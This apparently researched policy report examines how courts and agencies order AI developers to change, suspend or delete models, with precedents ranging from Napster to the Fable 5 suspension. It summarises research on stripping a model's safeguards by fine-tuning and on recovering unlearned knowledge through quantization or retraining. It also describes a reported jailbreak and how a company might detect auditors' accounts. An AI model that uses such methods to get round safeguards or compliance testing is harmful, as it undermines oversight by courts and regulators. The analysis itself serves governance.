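The orders that courts granted each affected one function, one website or one account, and almost everyone could carry on as before. Limited disruption was evidently not enough to win an order, since the publishers in *Concord* were refused one that users would never have noticed. They lost because the order they sought was vague and their harm looked financial. Amazon's order was clear, but the hacking law probably did not cover what Perplexity had done.

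None of the refusals depended on how many people used the product. The requests against Anthropic and Perplexity failed on ordinary grounds that would also have defeated them against a company with a thousand customers. So far, then, the AI cases provide little evidence that a system can be too widely used for a court to stop, and no evidence that a court would stop a widely used one. The patent and environmental cases remain the better guide to what happens when millions of people would lose a service.

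Florida's motion may be the first to test this, but the judge can avoid the question by granting only part of it. The requests about children's data and false safety claims resemble orders that courts already grant, and OpenAI could comply with both without taking ChatGPT away from any adult. The request to halt development resembles those orders the least. To win it, Florida would have to specify the safeguards and show that training the next model is likely to injure people in the state.

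## Carrying out an order: changing the model, checking compliance and punishing evasion

A judge who orders changes to a chatbot will usually let the company decide how to make them. The company has good reason to choose the cheapest method the order allows. The cheap methods mostly change what users see and leave the model with the ability that led to the lawsuit.

### Ways to change a model

The times and costs below are rough estimates for a large chatbot.

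| Method | Time | Cost | What it changes | Does it remove the ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Hours | Almost nothing | Text the model reads before each conversation | No |
| Return to an earlier version | About a day | Little | Which weights are running | Only if the earlier version lacked it |
| Filter | Hours to weeks | Moderate, plus a little for every request | What goes in and comes out | No |
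| Further training | Days to weeks | Thousands to millions of dollars | The weights, slightly | Seldom |
| Machine unlearning | Days to weeks | Similar to further training | The weights, aimed at chosen knowledge | Partly, and it often comes back |
| Full retraining | Months | Often hundreds of millions of dollars | All the weights | Mostly, if the company finds the right data |

OpenAI used the two quickest methods in April 2025, after an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter users and praise bad ideas. Within three days the company changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model reads before each conversation. It then restored the previous version, which took about a day, and ChatGPT stayed online throughout. Restoring an earlier version works when a recent update caused the harm. If every version of a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, the company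 has no safe version to restore. New instructions are even less reliable, because users can often get a model to disregard them.

Anthropic restored its two suspended models with a new classifier in less than three weeks, some of which it probably spent in talks with the government. The classifier targeted one demonstrated bypass, which is easier than blocking all of them. Utsunomiya and colleagues point out that a filter may leave copyrighted text in the weights, where a technical attack could recover it. They compare a developer who adds a filter afterwards to a thief who returns stolen property, which may reduce the punishment but does not undo the theft.

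Engineers can train a model further to refuse dangerous requests by showing it examples of such requests paired with refusals. This adjusts the weights so that refusals become more likely, but the model usually keeps the knowledge needed to answer. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, which cost them less than 20 cents. A company can screen the training that its customers request, but it can't screen training done by someone who has stolen the weights.

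### How much comes back after unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. A common method runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights to make the model less likely to produce a chosen text. Engineers also train the model on other text so that it keeps its general abilities.

Zhang and colleagues tested such methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). They made language models unlearn news articles and the Harry Potter books, then compressed the models to 4 bits by quantization, which saves memory by rounding every weight to one of 16 values. Companies often quantize models to cut running costs. With the unlearning methods that also protect general abilities, the models had kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and this rose to 83% after compression.

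This happens because these methods change each weight only slightly. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, and the compressed model stores weights in steps of 0.1. Both numbers round to 0.5, so compression cancels the change. An engineer could truthfully testify that a model had forgotten a book, and a colleague could later bring most of it back by accident when compressing the model. A court order should therefore require tests on the version the company runs, and new tests after each update.

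Someone can also restore the removed knowledge by training the model further. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che and colleagues found that 16 steps were enough to undo leading unlearning methods, whereas a full training run takes many thousands.

Lee and colleagues had better results in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They suppressed an ability in a model, made a copy, partly scrambled the copy's weights with random noise, and trained it to imitate the original's answers. Those answers no longer showed the ability, so the copy did not pick it up. On simple language and arithmetic tasks, the copy resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch without the relevant data, and took 60% to 80% as much computing to produce. For a model that cost $500 million to train, the method would still cost $300 million to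 $400 million.

All three studies used models far smaller than those behind popular chatbots such as ChatGPT, so their percentages can't be applied directly to those systems. But there is little reason to expect larger models to be easier to modify. Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2023), in *AI Model Disgorgement*, warned that unlearning can offer only probabilities, not guarantees, and that methods for estimating the influence of particular data break down in large networks.

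### Starting again

Retraining without the offending data is the surest method. Achille and colleagues, who worked at Amazon, considered it impractical to retrain every time somebody objects to some data. They also noted that a retrained model can behave differently enough to disrupt software that customers have built around the old one. Replacing a model may therefore still harm some of the people who depend on it.

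In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested how thoroughly retraining works. They filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities, and the models resisted 10,000 steps of training meant to teach them the missing material. However, they could still use dangerous information included in a prompt, so a retrained chatbot with web search could look up the missing information and use it.

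A company can make training data easier to remove later by splitting it into parts, training a separate small model on each part and combining the models' answers. If a court rules against some of the data, the company retrains or drops only the models that used it. With 100 equal parts, retraining one model takes roughly 1% of the computation used in the original training. If the unlawful data is spread over 20 parts, retraining takes roughly 20%, and if it is in all of them, the company has to start again.

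Achille and colleagues report that, in tests on image classification, such methods reduced the work of removal to as little as 0.3% of that needed for full retraining. The combined model was less accurate, though, because each small model had learned from less data. Splitting would work much better for a publisher's articles, which a company could keep together in one part, than for a dangerous skill, since the chemistry behind a nerve agent is scattered through thousands of ordinary textbooks.

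### Testing answers and looking for copies

An expert can test an order about a chatbot's answers by asking it questions. Suppose the order allows at most one in 10,000 requests for self-harm instructions to succeed. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is

(1 − p)^n

If a model fails on 1 in 10,000 requests, the chance of seeing no failures in about 30,000 tests is 5%. An expert who ran that many tests without a failure could therefore be fairly confident that the company had met a limit of 1 in 10,000, at least for requests like those in the tests, but determined users will look for wordings that nobody tested.

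The expert should use ordinary accounts that the company cannot recognise, because the company could apply stricter filters to an account it knew was the expert's. Volkswagen did something similar when it sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them.

A court could use logs of real conversations to check what happened outside the tests. Courts can evidently obtain such logs. In the *New York Times* lawsuit, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Users who confided in the chatbot may reasonably object.

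Deletion is much harder to check, because the expert has to show that something does not exist. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A company may also have backups, copies in several data centres, compressed versions, versions adapted for particular customers, and smaller models trained on the large one's answers.

An expert can search for exact copies with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so the expert would miss a version the company had trained a little further. The expert could instead compare how two models answer unusual questions. Similar mistakes would suggest a common origin, but they might also come from similar training data.

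*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying training data, computing work and a model's properties among the field's unsolved problems. It also lists "proof of learning", or evidence that a particular training process produced a particular set of weights. A working method would let a company show that it had trained a replacement without the forbidden data, but it would not show that the company had destroyed the old model.

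The FTC's early deletion orders relied mainly on the company's sworn statement. That gives some assurance, since lying in one is a crime and a large company would need many engineers to keep quiet. A judge could strengthen it by requiring the company to list every copy before deleting any, and to preserve the logs of who had opened or moved the files. A court-appointed expert could then compare the list with the logs and with bills from cloud companies, and question the engineers separately. Perez wants supervising authorities and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to such evidence. None of these measures would find a copy that someone had hidden on an offline drive.

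### Copies and servers beyond the court's reach

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model. In August 2024 Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and users soon put copies back up. A court could have ordered Runway, and perhaps Hugging Face, to stop offering the model, but it could not have enforced an order against everyone who had already downloaded it. Such an order might still reduce use by people who want a convenient download, but it would do little to stop a criminal who had kept a copy from using it.

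Copies at other companies are a smaller problem while the developer controls access to them. A cloud company that runs a model for its developer would probably have to stop once it knew of the order. A customer that had already bought its own copy and ran it independently probably would not have to stop, and neither would a competitor that had trained a model on the chatbot's answers.

A judge can order a company that is before the court to switch off its servers abroad. But a foreign partner with its own copy of the system may be outside the court's power, and a foreign court may refuse to help.

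Courts in Canada and Europe have disagreed about how far an order to an internet company should extend. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), a small Canadian technology company had sued a distributor for selling its products as the distributor's own and misusing its trade secrets. The distributor ignored court orders and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 web pages from its Canadian search results, but a judge ordered it to remove the distributor's websites from its results worldwide. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld that order seven to two, because most of the distributor's sales were outside Canada.

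In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the French privacy regulator wanted Google to remove certain links about individuals from its search results worldwide. The European Union's highest court held that EU law required Google to remove the links only from the versions of its search engine for EU countries, and to stop or seriously discourage people in the EU from reaching them through other versions.

The European court left national authorities free to order worldwide removal in suitable cases, so its ruling conflicts less with the Canadian one than it first appears. The Canadian judges thought hardly any country would object to stopping the sale of stolen designs, whereas countries disagree about when privacy should outweigh access to information. By this reasoning, a worldwide order would be easier to justify against a model that helps people make nerve agents than against one that is overly friendly.

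Enforcing a worldwide order abroad depends on other countries. About four months after losing in Canada, Google persuaded a federal judge in California to block enforcement of the *Equustek* order in the United States, on the ground that it conflicted with an American law protecting online services.

An American state court could limit an order to its own state fairly well if the order covered a chatbot's own app. Gambling apps already check a phone's location to keep out people in states where betting is illegal. A website can estimate a visitor's location from their internet address, but a virtual private network (VPN) makes the visitor appear to be somewhere else. When Pornhub blocked visitors in Florida in January 2025 to avoid the state's age-check law, residents could still reach it through a VPN.

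Compliance is harder when the model is inside another company's product. If a firm in Georgia uses the model to answer customers in Florida, the developer sees only requests from Georgia. It would need the firm's help to comply, or it might cut the firm off, much as Anthropic cut off everybody in June 2026.

### How Apple obeyed an injunction and defeated it

Even an order that a company is able to carry out may achieve nothing if the company finds a way around it. A recent example is the dispute between Apple and Epic, which a federal appeals court recounted in a December 2025 opinion included in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026).

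Apple took a 30% commission on digital purchases inside iPhone apps and banned developers from directing customers to cheaper ways of paying. In September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's antitrust claims but found that this ban broke California's unfair competition law. She ordered Apple to let developers include "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that led to other payment methods. The injunction took effect in January 2024, after the appeals.

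Apple had considered two plans in 2023. It could charge no commission on outside purchases but restrict the links, or it could charge 27% and drop most of the restrictions. Instead, it charged 27% and kept the restrictions. On a $10 purchase inside an app, Apple took $3.00 and the developer kept $7.00. On a $10 outside purchase, Apple took $2.70, so if processing the payment cost 40 cents, the developer kept $6.90.

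The developer would also lose customers, because Apple limited links to five set phrases, banned visible buttons, and showed a warning whose wording its employees had chosen because it "sounds scary". If a tenth of customers abandoned the purchase, the developer's average would fall to $6.21. Apple had modelled how many would need to do so before links stopped being worthwhile for developers. The judge found no evidence that any developer had taken up the offer and paid the commission.

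Epic complained in March 2024. Gonzalez Rogers suspected that Apple was hiding its reasons and ordered it to produce its internal documents. The documents showed that Apple had apparently chosen the commission in July 2023, six months before the date of the consultants' report it used to justify the figure. On 30 April 2025 she held Apple in civil contempt, prohibited any commission on outside purchases, and referred Apple and one of its officers to prosecutors for possible criminal contempt.

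The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in December 2025. The court read "prohibiting" to include making something too expensive for anyone to do, and compared Apple's commission to Maryland's attempt two centuries ago to tax a national bank out of existence. But it reversed the permanent ban on commissions. A civil contempt sanction must compensate the victim or push the offender to comply, and the ban did neither, because Apple could not end it by complying. The judges suggested that Apple should charge nothing until the trial judge had approved a reasonable fee, perhaps with help from a technical committee.

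They also doubted that any sanction could compensate Epic, since nobody could count the purchases people would have made. Users of an AI system could have the same trouble proving how much a company's evasion had harmed them.

On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to review one part of the decision. The question is whether a court may hold a party in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the injunction "is silent as to the conduct" (U.S. Supreme Court, *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026). Apple (2026) relies on a rule from the federal appeals court in Boston that an order's own text must clearly forbid "the precise conduct". Epic denies that the appeals courts disagree, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Supreme Court Will Consider Challenge to Contempt Order*. Epic has also told the justices that Apple's standard would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole"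 (Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*).

The federal government supports neither side but rejects a "spirit" standard, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments* (2026). Spotify, Microsoft, 32 states and the District of Columbia want the contempt ruling upheld, according to Levytam's *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (2026). The states' position is unsurprising, since they often seek injunctions themselves. Argument is scheduled for 11 January 2027, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket in *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026). On 13 August Justice Elena Kagan refused to pause the trial judge's work on the commission in the meantime.

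The Supreme Court did not take up Apple's other question, whether the injunction was too broad under *CASA* because it protected developers who had not sued. The Ninth Circuit had rejected that objection, so its ruling stands for now. This should help a plaintiff who needs an AI company to change its practices for everyone.

A victory for Apple would weaken contempt but not make injunctions useless. The Ninth Circuit found that two of Apple's link restrictions violated the injunction's literal text. Epic Games (2026) also argues that the trial judge could rewrite the injunction even without a contempt finding. The main problem would be delay. Fifteen months passed between the injunction taking effect and the contempt finding, long enough for an AI company to release several new models.

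An AI company could copy Apple's method fairly easily. Suppose a court orders it to offer a version of its chatbot that does not imitate a human friend. The company could make that version slower, hide it behind several menus and warn users that it is "less helpful". A better order would require equal speed, equally prominent placement and approval of the design before the deadline. A company that broke these terms would then violate the order's text as well as its purpose.

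Contempt law also gives an honest company some protection. Epic had to prove contempt by clear and convincing evidence, and a company is not in contempt if it has taken all reasonable steps to comply. A developer whose well-designed filter occasionally fails would have a good defence, unless its own documents showed that it had wanted the filter to fail.

### Orders that outsiders can check

| Order | How an outsider could check | What rests on trust |
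|---|---|---|
| Stop false safety claims | Read the company's advertising | Private sales talks |
| Suspend a public chatbot | Try to use it | Use inside the company |
| Block users in one state | Connect from that state | Users reached through other companies' products |
| Keep harmful answers below a set rate | Run thousands of tests from ordinary accounts | Requests that nobody tested |
| Remove knowledge from the weights | Have an expert try to restore it | Methods that the expert did not try |
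| Stop training new models | Inspect computing records and power use | Small training runs, or runs on rented computers elsewhere |
| Delete the weights | Inspect storage and logs, and question engineers | Hidden copies |

Compliance is easiest to check when a court suspends a public service. A chatbot with millions of users needs thousands of chips and a way for those users to reach it, so somebody would notice if it came back. A judge who doubts a company's honesty could therefore suspend the service and put an outside monitor in charge of the known copies of the weights. Unlike deleting the weights, this would let the company resume quickly if it won its appeal, although a hidden copy would defeat either order.

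## Widely used services that were switched off, and who ordered it

Courts, regulators and legislatures have all switched off services with millions of users, sometimes within hours. Most came back, and how soon depended heavily on who gave the order and whether anyone could overrule it.

| Service | People affected | Who gave the order | Time until it took effect | How long it lasted | What ended it |
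|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napster, 2001 | About 26 million at its peak | Federal judge | About a year, after a stay and an appeal | Permanently | Nothing; the company went bankrupt |
| WhatsApp in Brazil, 2015 and 2016 | About 100 million | Local judges, three times | Hours | From a few hours to about a day | Higher courts |
| X in Brazil, 2024 | About 20 million | Supreme Court justice | Hours | 39 days | X complied |
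| TikTok in the United States, 2025 | 170 million | Congress | Nine months | About 14 hours | A promise not to enforce the law |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Unknown | Data-protection authority | About a day | Four weeks | OpenAI made changes |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Passengers on nearly 400 aircraft | Aviation regulators | At once | 20 months in the United States | A new design and new training |
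| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Hundreds of millions, according to Anthropic | US Commerce Department | Under five hours | 19 days | A new classifier, after which the government lifted its controls |

Anthropic's figure probably counts everyone who had access to Fable 5, since few of them could have come to rely on it in three days.

### Napster and the filter that had to be perfect

Napster, launched in 1999, was a free program that let people copy music from one another's computers. Record companies sued, and in July 2000 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ordered Napster to stop the trading of their songs. The Ninth Circuit stayed her order hours before the deadline. In February 2001 it agreed that Napster was probably liable but found the order too broad. It ruled that the record companies had to list their songs and that Napster had to block those songs as far as its system allowed.

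Napster first blocked songs by file name, but users got around this by misspelling the names. At the start of July 2001 it stopped all file-sharing while it installed a filter that recognised the recordings themselves. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig recounts in his book *Free Culture* that Napster told the judge it could block 99.4% of the infringing files it had been told about, and that she wanted the remaining 0.6% pushed "down to zero". On 11 July she ordered Napster to stay offline until it had satisfied her. The Ninth Circuit suspended that order a week later, but by then Napster was planning a paid service and did not reopen the free one. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in March 2002, and Napster filed for bankruptcy in June.

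An order to filter perfectly is in practice an order to shut down, because even a filter that stops 99.4% of a million attempts lets 6,000 through. AI companies face the same problem. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. A judge who thought a shutdown excessive might therefore cause one by accident if the order allowed no errors.

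Napster's popularity didn't protect it in court, but the case is weaker evidence about chatbots than it seems. The judges gave little weight to users' loss because most use of Napster was unlawful copying, whereas most chatbot use is legal.

The order against Napster also did little for the record companies. Napster's users moved to Kazaa, Gnutella and similar programs, several of which had no central index that a judge could order anyone to filter. The research firm Webnoize estimated that people downloaded more files through four of these alternatives in August 2001 than through Napster in its busiest month.

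### Two Brazilian outcomes

Brazilian judges blocked WhatsApp three times because its owner had not handed over data for criminal investigations. They sent their orders to phone companies, which could cut WhatsApp off without its cooperation.

The first block, in December 2015, was meant to last 48 hours. An appeals judge ended it after about twelve, reasoning that millions of users should not suffer for the company's inaction and that a larger fine would be a better way to apply pressure. In May 2016 another judge ordered a 72-hour block, and an appeals court restored the service after about a day. The third block, that July, had no time limit. The president of Brazil's Supreme Court, Ricardo Lewandowski, suspended it the same afternoon because he found it disproportionate.

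In all three cases the judge ordered the block to make a company produce evidence. The orders were not meant to stop harm caused by WhatsApp itself, so a fine could serve the same purpose without affecting users. A fine is less attractive if the service is hurting people, because the harm continues while the company decides whether to pay. There was also some doubt about whether the company could comply, because by April 2016 WhatsApp encrypted all messages so that only the sender and recipient could read them.

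In August 2024, Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court ordered internet providers to block X, formerly Twitter. X had refused his orders to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy, and had closed its Brazilian office. Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a legal representative in the country, and ordered the block when it did not. He also set a fine of about $9,000 a day for anybody who used a VPN to get around the block, and froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, another company controlled by X's owner, Elon Musk.

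Musk had attacked Moraes in public for months, but X complied by blocking the accounts, appointing a representative and paying about $5 million in fines. Moraes restored access on 8 October.

WhatsApp's wider use may help explain why Brazil's blocks on it ended sooner than the block on X. WhatsApp had about five times as many users, and Brazilians relied on it to run shops and make medical appointments. The rank of the judges may explain as much. Local judges issued the WhatsApp orders, and a higher court could lift them within hours. Moraes, who ordered the block on X, sat on the highest court, and a panel of five justices, including him, unanimously upheld his order within three days.

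An American judge would find either method hard to copy, because an injunction under Rule 65 would not normally bind internet providers uninvolved in the case. But the leading American AI companies have their offices, bank accounts and executives in the United States, so a court could press them more directly than Moraes could press X.

### TikTok and the law nobody enforced

In April 2024 Congress gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the American service. After that, app stores and hosting companies that kept TikTok available would owe up to $5,000 for each user. With 170 million users the maximum came to

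170,000,000 × $5,000 = $850 billion

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline. The outgoing Biden administration said it would leave enforcement to its successor, but TikTok's suppliers wanted a firmer assurance. TikTok went offline late on 18 January and told users in a notice that Donald Trump, who would take office on the 20th, had indicated he would work on a solution. The next day Trump promised that companies would face no penalty for helping to restore it, and TikTok was back by early afternoon. Apple and Google kept it out of their app stores until 13 February.

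Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days and repeatedly extended that period. The law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way. ByteDance transferred control of the American business to a new company in January 2026 and kept a stake of just under 20%.

Congress had voted for the order by large majorities, the highest court had upheld it, and TikTok had obeyed it for one night. It still failed, because only the attorney general could enforce it and the president did not want to be blamed for taking away an app that half the country used. TikTok only had to survive until someone in power preferred to keep it running, and the blackout helped by showing voters what they would lose.

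The threat still had an effect. ByteDance gave up control of a business it had said it would not sell, though about a year late and on terms the president had approved. A future attorney general might also have sued over the year of violations, which is probably why Apple and Google hesitated. A popular service that survives an order may still have to make concessions to be safe from it.

An injunction won by a private plaintiff is harder to ignore than the TikTok law, because the plaintiff can ask the judge for contempt sanctions without the executive's permission, as Epic did against Apple. An injunction won by a state or the FTC is more like the TikTok law, since new leadership may drop it, as the FTC's did with the Rytr order.

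### ChatGPT's four weeks off in Italy

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, suspended ChatGPT's use of Italians' data on 30 March 2023. Its main reasons were that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no legal basis for using so much of it in training, produced false information about individuals, and did not check users' ages. A bug had also exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details ten days before the order. The order took effect immediately, and OpenAI blocked Italian visitors the next day.

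The Garante then published a list of what OpenAI had to do by 30 April. The company had to explain its use of data, let people object to it, and ask users their age, with a plan for proper age checks to follow. OpenAI did enough to reopen on 28 April. These conditions were modest, and anyone could check most of them by opening the website. None required a change to the model itself, so the Italian case shows that a regulator can quickly get a chatbot's terms changed, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a regulator could force a change to what the model can do.

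The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's suspension of ChatGPT to measure how much programmers depended on it. They compared the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around blocks also rose, so some programmers probably used them to get back to ChatGPT. ChatGPT was four months old at the time, and a similar suspension today would interrupt far more work.

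### Why the 737 MAX stayed on the ground for 20 months

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led an automatic flight-control system to push the nose down. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and Europe on the 12th. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed on the 13th, the last of the main regulators to do so, as Perez notes. Its order took effect immediately. Planes already in the air could finish their flights but not take off again.

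The FAA grounded the aircraft before investigators had established the cause. Its order set no end date, and the aircraft could return to service before the investigators finished. In November 2020, after Boeing had rewritten the software and the agency had reviewed the design again, the FAA lifted the ban and published a directive listing the changes each plane needed before it could fly. Pilots also needed new training.

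Aviation regulators know roughly what makes an aircraft fit to fly and have a procedure for approving repairs. AI regulators have no equivalent. If one suspended a model for helping with cyberattacks, it would have to devise a test for allowing the model back into service while users waited.

The grounding also disrupted the public less than one might expect from its length. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and Boeing lost billions of dollars, but passengers could fly on other aircraft. If the MAX had been the only airliner in service, regulators would have faced far more pressure to let it fly again. Suspending a chatbot is likewise less disruptive as long as its rivals are still running.

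### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials on Thursday night about a way around the model's safeguards. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models, with no details of the threat.

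The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running a script to test his access to Fable 5. The script got its last answer from the model shortly before 10 p.m. Eastern time, and a minute later it received an error message that recommended an older model, Opus 4.8.

The letter cited national security without specifics. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it was probably an "is informed" letter, which lets the department require an export licence from one company immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule needs. He thought the department's claim to legal authority was plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after Bloomberg published the letter, is more doubtful. The department relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China,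 but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. It is also unclear whether someone who types a question and reads the answer has received an export, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

No court settled this. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a software flaw, and that every other model it tested, including a small one of its own, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. Anthropic had also shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert,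 who told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide with a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic presents these as its own commitments, so it is hard to tell how many the government demanded.

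The Commerce Department evidently accepted more than 99%, although Judge Patel found Napster's 99.4% insufficient. This may be partly because she was enforcing a legal right in each song, while the department was managing a risk, which a filter can reduce to a level officials accept.

The Fable 5 case is the clearest evidence that a government can make a leading AI company withdraw its best model, but it is poor evidence about what would happen with a model people depend on. Fable 5 had been public for three days, customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, and probably few had built a product around the new model. A government would meet much more resistance if it tried this with a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years.

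### Courts as a check on other people's stops

Companies also ask courts to lift government shutdowns, and the public's dependence on what they provide then helps their case. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling at 33 rigs in the Gulf of Mexico. In *Hornbeck*, Judge Martin Feldman blocked the halt after less than four weeks. He called it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" and objected that the department had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that exploded.

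The drillers gained little from this, because the department's replacement moratorium began in July and ended in October, about seven weeks before the first would have expired. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf, permits for deepwater drilling fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The drillers also lost an award of more than $500,000 in legal fees when the appeals court reversed the contempt finding. So a court may quickly cancel an order to stop an activity and still be unable to restart it, because companies will not commit money to work that the government may halt again.

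Anthropic had a similar experience after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded on 27 February and 3 March 2026 by designating the company a "supply chain risk". They also told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products and barred defence contractors from any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California listed these measures in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and described the government's evidence for them as "slim".

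Judge Lin had already issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now* (2026) reports that she thought Anthropic was likely to prove that the government was punishing it for its public statements, that it had received no notice or chance to respond, and that the Pentagon had exceeded its powers. Lin (2026) left the Pentagon free to switch to another supplier by lawful means and delayed the order's effect for seven days. The government appealed but complied, certifying to the judge by 6 April that agencies had the order and had restored access to Anthropic's products.

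But the Pentagon had made a second designation under a different statute, and challenges to that one go to the D.C. Circuit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the court's 8 April order refusing to suspend the designation. In a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict. That comparison does not include anyone who relied on Claude.

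The final rulings split the same way. Lin permanently blocked the first designation on 27 August (MeriTalk). She found that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform military tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think the statute covered restrictions that Anthropic had been open about.

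The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems, even though a judge has found its parallel measure illegal. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

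The injunctions in *Hornbeck* and the Anthropic case have the same weakness. Each blocks one measure but leaves the government's other powers intact, and a large government usually has several.

### Courts and agencies in an emergency

Agencies are usually faster than courts. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, and the Commerce Department acted within a day of Amazon's call. Stopping Napster took a year of litigation, and Florida is apparently still waiting for a ruling on OpenAI. But courts can also act quickly. The Brazilian judges cut off WhatsApp in hours, and American judges can issue a temporary restraining order on the day a plaintiff asks for it. They rarely do this to a large company, partly because a judge has to wait for a plaintiff with evidence, while an agency can investigate on its own initiative.

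An agency buys its speed by acting on weaker evidence, and Posner's formula helps show when that is worthwhile. Suppose there is a chance p that a reported danger is real. A real danger does h dollars of harm for each day the service runs, a needless suspension costs users c dollars a day, and checking the report takes T days. Suspending the service first is the better bet if

p × h × T > (1 − p) × c × T

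The length of the check, T, cancels out, so it doesn't affect whether the agency should suspend first. With a 10% chance that the danger is real and a cost to users of $5 million a day, the agency should do so if a real danger would cause more than $45 million of harm a day. A serious cyberweapon might well exceed that, but the flaws Anthropic described would not. The length of the check does affect the cost of a mistake. A needless suspension would cost these users $95 million if it lasted 19 days and $15 million if it lasted three, so an agency that acts on thin evidence should have to review it quickly.

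Agencies also have more expertise than courts, though this advantage is less reliable than one might expect. The FAA's engineers understand flight controls, and after the first 737 MAX crash they estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its life. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In the Fable case, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, denied that the decision rested on a phone call. He told S&P Global that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for the technical assessment. He added that such letters need no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. A judge knows less about software than the centre does, but would have heard engineers from Anthropic and Amazon testify under oath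 before deciding.

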